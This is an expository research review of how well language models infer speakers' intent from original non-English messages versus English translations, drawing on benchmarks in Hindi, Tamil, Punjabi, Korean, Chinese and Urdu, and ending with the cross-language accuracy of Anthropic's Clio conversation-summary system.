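Native items make it harder to compare languages. *The Big Bang Theory* is about physicists in California, and *My Own Swordsman* is about the staff of an inn in imperial China, so the two sets of television questions differ in much more than language. Gemini averaged 86.7% on the English set and 90.0% on the Chinese one. People also did better on the Chinese set, and Gemini's lead over them was smaller there, at 7.5 points compared with 10 in English. There were too few items and people for either comparison to show which language Gemini understands better.

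Comparisons within one language are safer. The *PILAPS* results are good evidence that at least one recent model, reading Chinese directly, can choose the intended meaning of Chinese sitcom dialogue about as often as native speakers do. But choosing a meaning from a list is easier than working it out unaided.

These tests also can't show whether a model does better reading the original text than reading an English translation. A model that scores 90% on Chinese dialogue might score the same or much lower on a good English translation. To find out, researchers would have to test the model on both versions of the same items, and none of these studies did.

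## What a translation into English drops, keeps and adds

How well a model can infer a sender's goal from an English translation depends partly on what the translator did with the cues in the original. Some cues have no English equivalent. Others survive in the words but mean little to a reader who doesn't know the custom behind them. These are examples of the cues most at risk, the last three from Singh and colleagues:

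| Cue | Original | Likely English | What an English reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of politeness | Korean: *Siksa hasyeosseoyo?* | "Have you eaten?" | The speaker is showing respect. To a close friend, she would say *Bap meogeosseo?* |
| Kinship term | Hindi: *Tau* | "Uncle" | He is the father's elder brother, not the younger one. |
| Ritual phrase | Tamil: *Kai nenachu po* | "Wet your hands and go" | The host is inviting a departing guest to stay and eat. |
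| Soft refusal | Hindi: *Dekhte hain, try karungi* | "Let's see, I'll try" | The speaker is politely declining. |
| Word for a time | Hindi: *kal* | "Tomorrow" or "yesterday" | The Hindi word can mean either, so the translator had to choose. |

Korean speakers use verb endings to show their relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) describes six speech styles: four formal ones, which depend on the two people's social positions, and two informal ones for people who are fairly close. An employee who uses an informal style with her boss is being either friendly or rude, but the English translation shows neither. A translator could add "sir" to the polite sentences, but doing so every time would make an ordinary office conversation sound servile.

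Kinship terms are easier to translate accurately, but the result is clumsy. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, point out that Hindi has separate words for a father's elder brother (*Tau*) and younger brother (*Chacha*). "Father's elder brother" is correct English, but nobody greets a relative that way, so a translator will usually write "uncle". In Malayalam, it is polite to address a friend's older sister by her name and a word for elder sister, as in "Anjana chechi", and disrespectful to call her just "Anjana". A translator could easily write both as "Anjana", and an English reader couldn't tell which speaker was being polite.

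A translator can get every word of a ritual phrase right and still mislead the reader. A Malayalam speaker who says *poyittu varam*, "I will go and come back", is saying goodbye, not promising to return soon. Japanese speakers often soften a request by starting with a short apology, according to *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), and an English reader may wonder what the speaker is apologizing for. Other rituals are easy to understand because English has similar ones. For example, Punjabi and English-speaking hosts both serve guests food and say it's nothing special.

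A translation into English only partly preserves soft refusals. English speakers also say "we'll see" when they mean no, so a reader may suspect that "Let's see, I'll try" is a refusal. But the reader will judge how likely this is by how often English speakers refuse this way.

English can also force a translator to add information. The Hindi word *kal* can mean yesterday or tomorrow. The verb usually shows which, but a translator who gets it wrong gives the reader a definite day with no sign of doubt. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, and *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating into English often fill the gap incorrectly, for instance by reversing who did something and who it was done to. That mistake could attribute one person's wish to someone else.

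Translators lose some cues only through carelessness. One Tamil speaker compares two pumpkins, saying that *this* one looks less ripe and *that* one looks better. English has the same contrast, but a translator who writes "the pumpkin" both times loses the comparison.

Many hints survive translation intact. When a Punjabi aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", an English reader who knows that he is late will recognise the sarcasm. All five models that Singh and colleagues tested on the Punjabi interpreted the greeting as a sincere welcome. The cue is present in both languages, so the limits of English don't explain their mistake.

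### How models handled messages in four Indian languages

*VakyArth* (Singh et al., September 2026) has 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote them from scratch, often mixing in English words as people do in daily life. The items cover indirect speech acts, implicature, social conventions, deixis (words whose meaning depends on the time, place or speaker) and coherence (how the parts of a longer text fit together).

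The items come in three formats. In the multiple-choice questions, a model picks one of four interpretations. In the inference questions, it reads a passage and a statement, and says whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the translation items, it translates a message into English. The researchers scored these translations with COMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with the original and with a human translation.

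These are the models' average scores over the four languages and five topics:

| Model | Multiple choice | Inference | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 43% | 0.81 |
| Sarvam 105B | 77% | 43% | 0.66 |
| Command A 111B | 74% | 46% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 35% | 0.66 |

Gemma did best on multiple choice and translation, although Sarvam and Command A are much larger and Sarvam's developers trained it specifically on Indian languages. None of the five is among the strongest public models of December 2026. The researchers also presented the main test in Latin letters, which many Indians use when typing. Multiple-choice accuracy was 70.6% in Latin letters and 76.5% in each language's own script.

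When models chose a wrong interpretation, it was the literal one 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The researchers calculated this only for questions where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading. The models were reading the original languages, so translation can't have caused these errors, and giving a model the original doesn't guarantee that it will use the cues there.

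The models showed a similar bias on the inference questions. When a passage contradicted a statement, they answered that it implied the statement 53.8% of the time and answered correctly only 23.1% of the time. "Contradicts" was the correct answer to 57.5% of the questions, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored higher than all five models.

But some of these correct answers are debatable. In one item, an aunt tells a younger relative "You look quite thin", and the models have to judge the statement that she was mocking the relative's health. The official answer is that the passage contradicts the statement, because such remarks are a conventional way of showing concern in Punjabi culture. Four of the models answered that the passage neither implies nor contradicts the statement, which is reasonable for anyone who thinks an aunt could occasionally mean the remark unkindly.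 Only one native speaker wrote the items for each language, and Singh and colleagues didn't give the test to others, so it's unclear how often other native speakers would agree with the official answers.

Models that understood a language better did not reliably translate it better. Llama 3 got only 34% of the Punjabi multiple-choice questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but its translations from Punjabi averaged 0.73 on COMET. Sarvam got 80% of the Malayalam questions right, but its translations from Malayalam averaged only 0.36. Its translation scores were almost the same for all five topics, which suggests a general problem with its output rather than trouble with hints.

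Llama's result is easier to explain, because a model can translate the mother's question about the holiday as "Son, is it a holiday today?" without inferring that she is giving an order. A good literal translation is therefore not evidence that the model understood the message, and the reader may still have to infer the speaker's goal.

The 374 comprehension items are spread over four languages, five topics and two formats, which leaves about nine for each combination. So the averages are more trustworthy than the score for any one language and topic.

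### What the human ratings measured

Singh and colleagues also had people rate 416 translations of 104 items, made by four of the models (all except Command A). One native speaker of each language read the original, an English explanation of it and the model's translation, then rated how much of the intent survived. A score of 5 meant the translation preserved all of the intent, including tone and cultural nuance. A 2 meant some of it was lost and the translation felt too literal, and a 1 meant it was completely lost.

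The ratings agreed well with COMET. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.81, and their Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the translations, was 0.86. Within each language, the Spearman correlation was lower, between 0.77 and 0.81, so some of the overall agreement probably reflects differences between languages. Models translated some languages much worse than others, and a metric can give those translations lower scores without being sensitive to hints.

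The paper says that the agreement was weakest for implicature and deixis. Its figures support this if one compares rankings, but not if one uses Pearson correlations:

| Topic | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Deixis | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Implicature | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Speech acts | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Social conventions | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Coherence | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Most of these differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they are weak evidence about which kind of meaning COMET handles worst.

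Individual failures can still be serious. A Malayalam speaker at the back gate of a station says, "Don't come here; stay where you are". Qwen3 translated this as "Come here; you stand there", which scored 0.78 on COMET but only 1 out of 5 from the human rater. A Punjabi speaker warns someone not to take advice from Surinder, who is a fool. In Sarvam's version, somebody made a fool of himself by *not* listening to Surinder. That translation scored 0.76 on COMET and again 1 from the rater. These are ordinary mistranslations rather than subtle losses of tone, but both would lead a reader to infer the opposite of what the speaker wanted.

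Each language had only one rater, so nobody can check whether another native speaker would have given similar ratings. The raters also knew what each message meant before they judged its translation. They had instructions to mark down overly literal versions, but someone who has just read the Tamil may read "Wet your hands and go" as an invitation, while an English reader sees a remark about hygiene.

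### Shifts in politeness and tone

Studies from before 2025, now mainly of historical interest, found that both human and machine translation lost politeness. *Translating Politeness across Cultures* (Kumar and Jha, 2021) examined human translations of Hindi texts on health and tourism into English. Hindi speakers can use the particle *to* to soften an uncomfortable question, such as asking whether a patient feels discomfort when someone presses part of her body. The English version began "Whether the patient feels any problem", which is neither polite nor grammatical. Kumar and Jha found no example that kept both the structure and the politeness. But they looked at only a little of the data, and the project's translators had to stay as close as possible to the Hindi structure, so a translator who was free to rephrase could have done better.

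Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing*, found that Microsoft's translator gave the same Chinese sentence for "Could you please proofread this article?" and "Can you proofread this article?", although English speakers had rated the first as more polite. They also translated messages from English into Chinese and back to see which cues were likely to be lost. Of 18 cues, four disappeared more often than not: "please", "could you" and similar forms, fillers such as "uh", and swearing. Losing them made polite people sound blunter and angry people sound calmer. Some of these cues may have survived in the Chinese and disappeared only in the translation back into English.

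Current systems are much better at translation, but the same kind of problem remains. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten translation setups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate, on 5,624 messages from film and television subtitles. For each message, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions and then judged the translations against it. Some questions were about content, some about the speaker's intent and tone, and some about social fit, such as whether the translation used the right level of respect. These are the average percentages of checks that translations into each language passed:

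| Type of check | Korean | Indonesian | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 83 | 84 | 85 | 70 |
| Intent and tone | 67 | 75 | 72 | 57 |
| Social fit | 56 | 66 | 68 | 51 |

Every setup did best on content and worst on social fit, but the true gap is probably smaller than the table shows. Native speakers who checked a sample were more lenient than Gemini in three of the four languages, mainly about tone and social fit, though they hadn't seen the originals. Three of the ten setups also received only the sentence, with no description of who was speaking to whom, so they had little chance of choosing the right level of respect.

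The study didn't include English. English has no equivalent of the Korean verb endings, so a translator can't choose the wrong one, but also can't use one to convey what the original did. The result is still relevant because it shows that a translation can keep the facts and lose the speaker's stance. *Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) and Haznitrama and Oh both report that standard automatic metrics often miss this difference.

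A translation can also make a speaker sound harsher. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tested models on memes from films, including the Soviet comedy *Pokrov Gates*. One sarcastic line is literally "Culinarian!", and the approved translation is "Some cook you are!" GPT-5.2 sometimes turned it into a plain insult, such as "You helpless oaf!" An analyst who saw only that version would recognise the contempt but miss that the speaker was joking about someone's cooking. The model was more likely to do worse on this film when its prompt included an analysis of the meme.

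Translation may also change the emotional tone of a whole text. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, counted positive words, negative words and epistemic words, which show how sure a speaker is, in Russian presidents' press conferences at international summits. The Russian transcripts used fewer emotional words than is usual in Russian, but the English translations, both official and by Google Translate, used about as many as is usual in English. An unusually restrained speaker may therefore sound ordinary in translation. But the researchers compared the Russian with media texts and the English with Google's collection of books, so part of the difference may come from using different kinds of text as baselines.

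Google Translate also used a narrower range of words for certainty and doubt than human translators did when translating three classic Russian novels. If a program translates several Russian expressions of doubt with the same English word, a reader can't tell whether the speaker is nearly certain or guessing. This can also obscure the speaker's goal, because someone who wants to avoid a commitment may deliberately choose a vague expression.

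In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) had two small models translate a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English. Both translations contained more emotional words than the originals. The shifts were modest but systematic, and the two models differed most in highly emotional passages. However, the direction of the shift depended on how the researchers measured emotion, and they didn't test whether readers would notice it. The study is better evidence that translation models alter emotion in characteristic ways than that English translations generally exaggerate feelings.

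### When a translator makes the meaning clearer

A translator who knows both cultures can also add context that the original lacks. *PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3,000 sentence pairs in which translators added or replaced something to help readers from another culture, a practice called explicitation. Nearly all the sentences come from TED talks, and the rest come from the European Parliament. In one talk, a speaker tells someone he must have been educated "here". The Dutch translator changed this to "in the US and not in India", because a Dutch reader wouldn't know where "here" was. Another translator explained that Yellowstone is a nature park in the US known for its geysers.

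All the translations in *PETra* are from English into other languages, so it offers only an analogy for translation into English. But the reason for adding information applies in any direction. An English reader may understand more from "my father's elder brother" than from the literal "uncle", or from "on Wednesday" than from "the day after tomorrow". A reader unfamiliar with the culture might even understand a good translation better than the original with a dictionary.

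Osmelak and colleagues' classifier detected explicitation, or spelling out what the source leaves implicit, in only about 3% of the sentence pairs it checked. Of the 3,754 additions and replacements they recorded, 46% were conversions between systems, such as miles into kilometres or "high school" into the German *Gymnasium*, and 26% explained or replaced names. Only 8% added other background or clarified something like "here". The categories don't include explaining that a question is really an order, so although *PETra* shows that translators explain references, it doesn't show that they routinely explain hints.

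According to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), professional interpreters aim to convey what a speaker meant rather than just what the speaker said, adding enough explanation for the audience to follow. They may tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets, but they should leave deliberate rudeness unchanged. This describes good practice, not how often interpreters succeed. It also requires interpreters to judge the speaker's intent before anyone else can.

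Models can do something similar if the prompt asks for it. Haznitrama and Oh gave seven models about 1,090 difficult messages with four sets of instructions. Translations passed 36.4% of the checks when the model had to translate literally with no context, and 40.3% when it also had a description of the situation. Asking the model to consider the purpose, audience and tone raised the score to 49.0%. The last set also gave it information about the two cultures and told it to make important implicit context explicit, which raised the score to 51.3%.

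Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 40.3% to 75.2%, while two smaller models did worse with the last set of instructions than with the one before. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the literal prompts included an instruction not to adapt the tone, and models then lost points on the checklists for not adapting it. Gemini had also written those checklists using the same kind of cultural information that the last prompt provided.

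Making a hint explicit can also remove information. Singh and colleagues explain that the Tamil farewell is a face-saving formula that lets a guest decline gracefully. If a translator writes "Please stay and eat", the reader learns it is an invitation but may think the host will be hurt if the guest leaves. A translator can avoid this by keeping the literal words and adding a note: "Wet your hands and go [a customary invitation to stay for a meal]". The reader then has both the wording and the custom, and can tell the translator's interpretation, which may be wrong, from what the host said.

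## Giving a model the original or an English translation

A translation that drops some of a message's cues can still help a model that reads English much better than the original language. Suppose English translations keep the necessary cues in 80 of 100 Hindi messages, and a model correctly interprets 90% of those 80 and none of the others, for a total of 72. If it correctly interprets only 60 of the messages in Hindi, it gets 12 more right with the translations. A model that also gets 72 right in English but 85 in Hindi would get 13 fewer right with the translations.

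In this simple picture, translate-first does better than direct reading when

k × e > d

Here k is the share of messages whose cues survive translation, e is the share of those messages that the model interprets correctly in English, and d is the share of all the messages that it interprets correctly in the original. A higher score after translation therefore doesn't show that k is close to one. As models get better at Hindi, d rises, so translation can stop being worthwhile even if the translations are no worse. If the same model translates the messages, its weakness in Hindi can also lower k, because it may miss an implied meaning and write English that is, as Singh and colleagues put it, "fluent but wrong".

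### Intent, hate speech and mood

No study appears to have compared how well a model infers senders' goals from their original messages and from English translations of them. Evidence from related tasks is also limited.

*How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent experiment on intent classification, which seems similar to inferring a goal. It gave five small models 6,000 requests in French and 6,000 in Hindi, and asked them to choose the user's intent from a list. The researchers translated the instructions and the list but never the requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether models do better with the original or an English translation. With everything in Hindi, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was a third lower than with English instructions and an English list, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 11% lower. Qwen2.5-7B did 7% better with Hindi instructions and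 an English list. The example request states the user's intent openly, asking for a reminder to go shopping at 5 p.m. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion recognition tests, also compares prompts in English with prompts in the language of the text. English prompts usually worked better, but this doesn't show whether translating the text would have helped.

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) made a more direct comparison, using hate speech. Five models labelled roughly 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The posts were in Urdu script, Urdu written in Latin letters, or a mixture of Urdu and English. Each model also translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most stable model, and for 31.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, the least stable. GPT-4o flagged 2.4% of posts as hateful or offensive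 only in translation, and Qwen flagged 9.9%.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe the posts flagged only in English as harmful posts that the models missed in Urdu. But the measure compares a model's two labels with each other, not with a human's, so some of these posts may be harmless and just sound harsher in English. In more than two-thirds of Qwen's changes, the model instead flagged the post only in the original or switched between "hateful" and "offensive". The study is good evidence that translation changes many judgements, but it doesn't show whether the original or the translation led to better ones.

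The choice of translator also affected how many labels changed. On a sample of 125 posts, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 10% to 14% of their labels when they read their own translations, and 12% to 15% when they read Google's. They changed 19% to 25% when they read translations from NLLB-200, an open translation model that probably handles Urdu less well.

Older results seem to favour translation more clearly. In *The Skipped Beat*, Zhang, Doan and colleagues (2023) took 16 sets of hate speech and humour questions in languages other than English, and kept only the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. When GPT-3.5 translated these into English and answered again, it got some right in every set. But its score could not fall, because it started with no correct answers, and the researchers didn't test whether translation would spoil the answers it had originally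 got right. GPT-4, given the originals, beat GPT-3.5, given translations, on 12 of the 16 sets. The selection favoured GPT-4, since the questions were GPT-3.5's mistakes, but the result fits the expectation that a model that understands the original better has less need of a translation.

Two studies from 2025 help explain why translation sometimes improves a model's judgements and sometimes worsens them. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 126 Spanish tweets, and ambiguous translation contributed to about 20% of these errors. Some translations softened the insult *pendejo* to "fool". In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B translated posts into English for a small classifier built to detect toxic English. This combination beat Llama's own judgements of both the originals and the translations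 in six of seven languages with little training data. Translation can therefore help by making a good English tool usable, as well as by giving a model text that it reads more easily.

Judging a writer's mood is closer to social attribution. *Lost without translation* (2025) collected 247 phrases that speakers of 11 Indian languages use for four mood states, including depression and euphoric mania, and tested whether embeddings of the phrases formed groups that matched the moods. Embeddings of the original phrases scored 0.002, meaning the groups hardly matched the moods. Embeddings of English translations scored 0.61 with human translations and 0.60 with Gemini's.

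The best score, 0.67, came from translating the human translators' English into Chinese and using a Chinese embedding model. Translating English into Chinese can't recover anything the English lost, so the higher score must come from the wording of the Chinese, the embedding model or chance. The experiment is also weak evidence of how well chat models read these languages. Gemini's translations were about as useful as people's, so it must have understood many of the phrases that the embedding models couldn't group.

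*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English posts with their Chinese translations. GPT-4o and Qwen3 tended to rate the writer's depression as more severe in English. With Google's translations, GPT-4o overestimated severity only in English for 32 posts and only in Chinese for 13. It underestimated severity only in English for 15 posts and only in Chinese for 24. The shift was small, but an analyst comparing writers across languages could mistake it for a difference between the writers. Because the posts were translated from English into Chinese, the study can't show what happens to messages from Chinese speakers. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) notes that earlier studies in this field had not compared datasets originally in other languages with machine-translated versions of them.

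### Reading, recall and fact-checking

Researchers have compared the two approaches more often on tasks that don't involve a sender's intent. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) divided prompts into four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, worked examples and the output. Each part could be in English or the original language, which gives 16 combinations for prompts with examples and 8 for prompts without. They tried these 24 combinations on four tasks covering 35 languages, using GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and other models of that period.

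For most languages, some mixture of original and translated text did better than translating everything or nothing. This is partly because the best of 24 scores on a few hundred questions is likely to be a lucky one. GPT-3.5's results at the two extremes are easier to interpret, and they depended on the task. Translating everything beat translating nothing in 9 of 11 languages when the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but translating nothing did better in 10 of 11 when it had to find the answer to a question in a passage.

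The design of the tasks can explain much of this. The answer to a reading question had to match a phrase in the original passage, so an English answer had to be translated back into the passage's language, which could introduce errors. The sentence pairs needed only a label. They also came from a test first written in English, so they contained few cues that translating them into English could remove.

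In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split within one task. They wrote 2,147 factual questions in nine languages, based on Wikipedia. Some were general questions about topics with pages in many languages, such as which continent the Nile flows through. Others were language-specific questions about topics with a page in only one language, such as which city the Vietnamese commune of Đăk Rơ Wa belongs to. GPT-4o translated the questions into English, and 12 models, including DeepSeek R1 and another version of GPT-4o, answered them in both the original language and English.

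Translation helped most models with the general questions in most languages, but models generally did better with the originals on the language-specific questions. The English question about the commune asks for the same fact as the Vietnamese one, so a loss of meaning is not the obvious explanation. A model has probably read about the commune mainly in Vietnamese, and the Vietnamese wording may make it easier to recall what it read. The same could be true of a conventional hint. A model that has often seen Tamil hosts say *Kai nenachu po* might recognise the invitation from those words but not from "Wet your hands and go". If so, an accurate translation could make a message harder for a model to interpret, even if a well-informed English reader would understand it.

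The largest gains from translation come from Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, published in November. Two small models from 2024 judged 190 claims in each language, using evidence from fact-checking articles. Shah also had GPT-4o-mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English. These are the models' accuracy scores, in percent:

| Model | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated | English |
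|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 64.2 | 17.9 | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | 51.1 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 58.4 |

Translation into English raised Llama's score by 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian. Qwen, which did better with the originals, gained only 4 and 8 points, as one would expect if translation mainly makes up for trouble reading the original language. These gains are therefore probably a poor guide to how much translation would help the strongest models of December 2026, which read both languages far better than Llama 3.1 8B.

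Shah attributes part of the remaining gap between translated Romanian and English to context lost in translation. But the English claims were different and may have been easier. The scores are also a doubtful measure of accuracy. Nearly all the claims were false, and Shah counted an answer as correct only if it was "refuted". Llama's German score works out at 134 correct answers out of 190, but only 109 of the German claims were labelled "refuted". The scores may therefore show how often a model answered "refuted", whether or not that was right. If so, translation made Llama reject claims much more often, which was usually right in this collection but wouldn't be in a more balanced one.

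### Separating the message from the reasoning

When a model does better with a translation, it may be because it reads the English more easily or because it then reasons in English. Comparing an all-Hindi prompt with an all-English one can't show which, since the input language and the reasoning language change together. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in a study of moral judgement, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

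They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Each story existed in English and Chinese. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4, judged every story four times: in each language, with an instruction to reason in English or in Chinese. Li and colleagues recorded how often a model blamed the narrator. These are the percentages for Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, on the Reddit dilemmas:

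| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Chinese story | 57.4 | 30.9 |

If Y(s, r) is the percentage for story language s and reasoning language r, with E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are:

- input effect = ½ × ( |Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)| )
- reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| )

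The input effect is the difference between the rows of the table, and the reasoning effect is the difference between the columns. For Ernie, changing the story's language moved the percentage by 2.5 and 2.8 points, an average of about 2.7. Changing the reasoning language moved it by 21.2 and 26.5 points, an average of about 23.9.

Ernie was an extreme case. Li and colleagues conclude that, on average across the nine models, the reasoning language mattered about twice as much as the input language. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning effect was 7.2 percentage points and the input effect was 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the effects were 6.9 and 3.3.

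The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Applying the formulas to the percentages the paper lists for each model gives 7.2 and 11.3 points for the Reddit dilemmas, and 2.0 and 6.2 for the Chinese ones. Grok-4's listed percentages change by more than the share of its verdicts that changed, which is impossible, so some of the percentages are probably wrong. The reasoning effect is larger in either case, but the ratio could be well above or below two.

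Many changes in individual verdicts also cancel out in the averages. If a translation makes a model blame ten narrators it had excused and excuse ten it had blamed, the percentage blamed stays the same. In the paper, changing the story's language altered about 18% of individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, the same as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language altered 16% of verdicts, compared with 13% for the reasoning language. These figures matter more than the averages to someone who wants to know what one particular sender meant, and they give no reason to think that the language of the message matters less than the reasoning language.

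### Whether translation or the instruction caused the effects

Li and colleagues checked the translations, for which DeepSeek R1 had translated the Reddit stories into Chinese and Qwen3-235B had translated the Chinese ones into English. The average similarity between the embeddings of originals and translations was 0.71 for the Reddit stories and 0.79 for the Chinese ones, where 1 would be identical. Models' ratings of the moral considerations in each story, such as harm and loyalty, correlated at 0.89 and 0.83 between the two versions. Two bilingual speakers also read a sample and confirmed that the translations preserved the content and moral framing.

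They then repeated the experiment on the Reddit dilemmas with Google's translations. Across the eight models that completed it, the input effect was 3.4 points and the reasoning effect was 7.8, close to the original result. This is good evidence that the averages aren't specific to one translator.

These checks would be less reassuring in a study of goals, because a story can keep its moral problem in translation and still lose a small sign of what the narrator wants. The original translation prompt specified natural, colloquial text with cultural adaptation where appropriate, so "YouTube" became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and "frenemy" became "plastic sister". Any rewording can also change a model's answer, as Kunievsky and Evans found in English, so a paraphrase might have changed some of the same verdicts.

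To control the reasoning language, the prompt told a model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thought only in that language, so the reasoning effect might come from the model playing a character. Models also didn't always follow the instruction. When Ernie was given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese and told to reason in English, it never did, yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6% of them, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain that difference, so the instruction itself probably had an effect. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5.

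In a small follow-up with 30 stories and three models, Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese but told the models to keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by only 12% to 33%, so a simple instruction doesn't seem to remove the effect. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, counted in characters, and the shorter reasoning may have contributed to the more lenient verdicts.

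### The same experiment for goals

Moral judgement and goal inference both depend on what a reader considers normal behaviour. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. When the story and reasoning were in English, a model called her request an unnecessary restriction on guests under stress. When both were in Chinese, it wrote that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families, although nothing in the story suggests that the family is Chinese. A model that reasons in English about the Hindi holiday question might similarly judge it by how English-speaking parents talk. The reasoning language could thus change the likelihood in Bayes' rule even when the model has the original words.

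The size of the effects doesn't carry over. Li and colleagues studied only English and Chinese, and measured how severe models were, not whether they were right. For many messages, a sender or several native readers can confirm the goal, so researchers could measure accuracy instead. They would give a model messages written by Hindi speakers, either in Hindi or in English translation, and have it reason in either language. If A(m, r) is the percentage of goals it infers correctly, with m for the language of the message, r for the reasoning language, and H and E for Hindi and English, then:

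- message effect = ½ × ( [A(E, H) − A(H, H)] + [A(E, E) − A(H, E)] )
- reasoning effect = ½ × ( [A(H, E) − A(H, H)] + [A(E, E) − A(E, H)] )

These formulas keep the signs to show whether English helps or hurts. The two effects add up to the difference between an all-Hindi and an all-English prompt. The researchers would also need to avoid giving the model a persona, check which language it reasoned in, use more than one translator, and include Hindi paraphrases to see how much of the message effect comes from rewording alone.

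Suppose that a model produced these invented results:

| | Reasoning in Hindi | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi message | 70% | 78% |
| English translation | 64% | 74% |

Reasoning in English raised accuracy by 9 points, while translating the message into English lowered it by 5. A comparison of only all-Hindi and all-English prompts would show the net rise from 70% to 74%, which could be mistaken for a benefit of translating the message. This model would do best reading the message in Hindi and reasoning about it in English.

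## Translated messages in deployed systems

Anthropic already uses models to read messages in many languages and report on them in English. Its Clio system groups people's conversations with Claude so that analysts can learn what people use Claude for without reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) describe how the system works and how they checked its accuracy.

### Summaries of chatbot conversations

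In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each conversation in its original language and answered a question about it, such as what the user was asking for. Its prompt required an answer in English, in at most two sentences and without names. A program then grouped similar answers, and a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a title and description for each group. Most analysts see only these titles and descriptions.

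Every step after the first uses only Haiku's English summaries, so no later step can correct a mistake in them. Suppose the son sends Claude his mother's question about the holiday and asks, in Hindi, how to reply. Haiku might correctly write that the user wanted help responding to a parent's order, or it might miss the order and write that he wanted help answering a question about a holiday.

A summary can lose a sign of the user's goal even when the whole conversation is in English. In one chat from a public collection, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' complaints against England, still marked "(1 Point)", which suggests that it came from a graded quiz. The summary correctly described a request to answer multiple-choice questions about colonial history but left out the point value. Clio put the conversation in a broad group for academic writing, research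 and educational content. An analyst looking at that group wouldn't know that this user might have been cheating.

To test Clio across languages, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Each belonged to one of 20 topics, such as financial planning and investment. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 95.4% in English, 94.1% in Hindi, 93.9% in Arabic and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15.

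This is good evidence that Clio can identify topics in many languages, but the test didn't cover users' goals. If someone shares a poem hoping for praise and the summary describes a request for criticism, the conversation can still be filed under the right topic. Claude wrote the test messages from descriptions of their subject, so the requests in them were probably more explicit than those in real messages and relied less on local ways of hinting.

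Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This check comes closer to measuring communicative intent, but a summary can be accurate without including why the user made the request. Tamkin and colleagues don't break the result down by language. They acknowledge that Clio may miss sarcasm or misinterpret slang, and that it can't definitively determine what users intend.

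These limits affect what Anthropic can conclude from Clio's comparisons between languages. For example, in Clio's results, elder care was a more common topic in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others. The accuracy test supports this finding about topics, but it doesn't show whether the users were looking after their own parents or writing reports on social policy.

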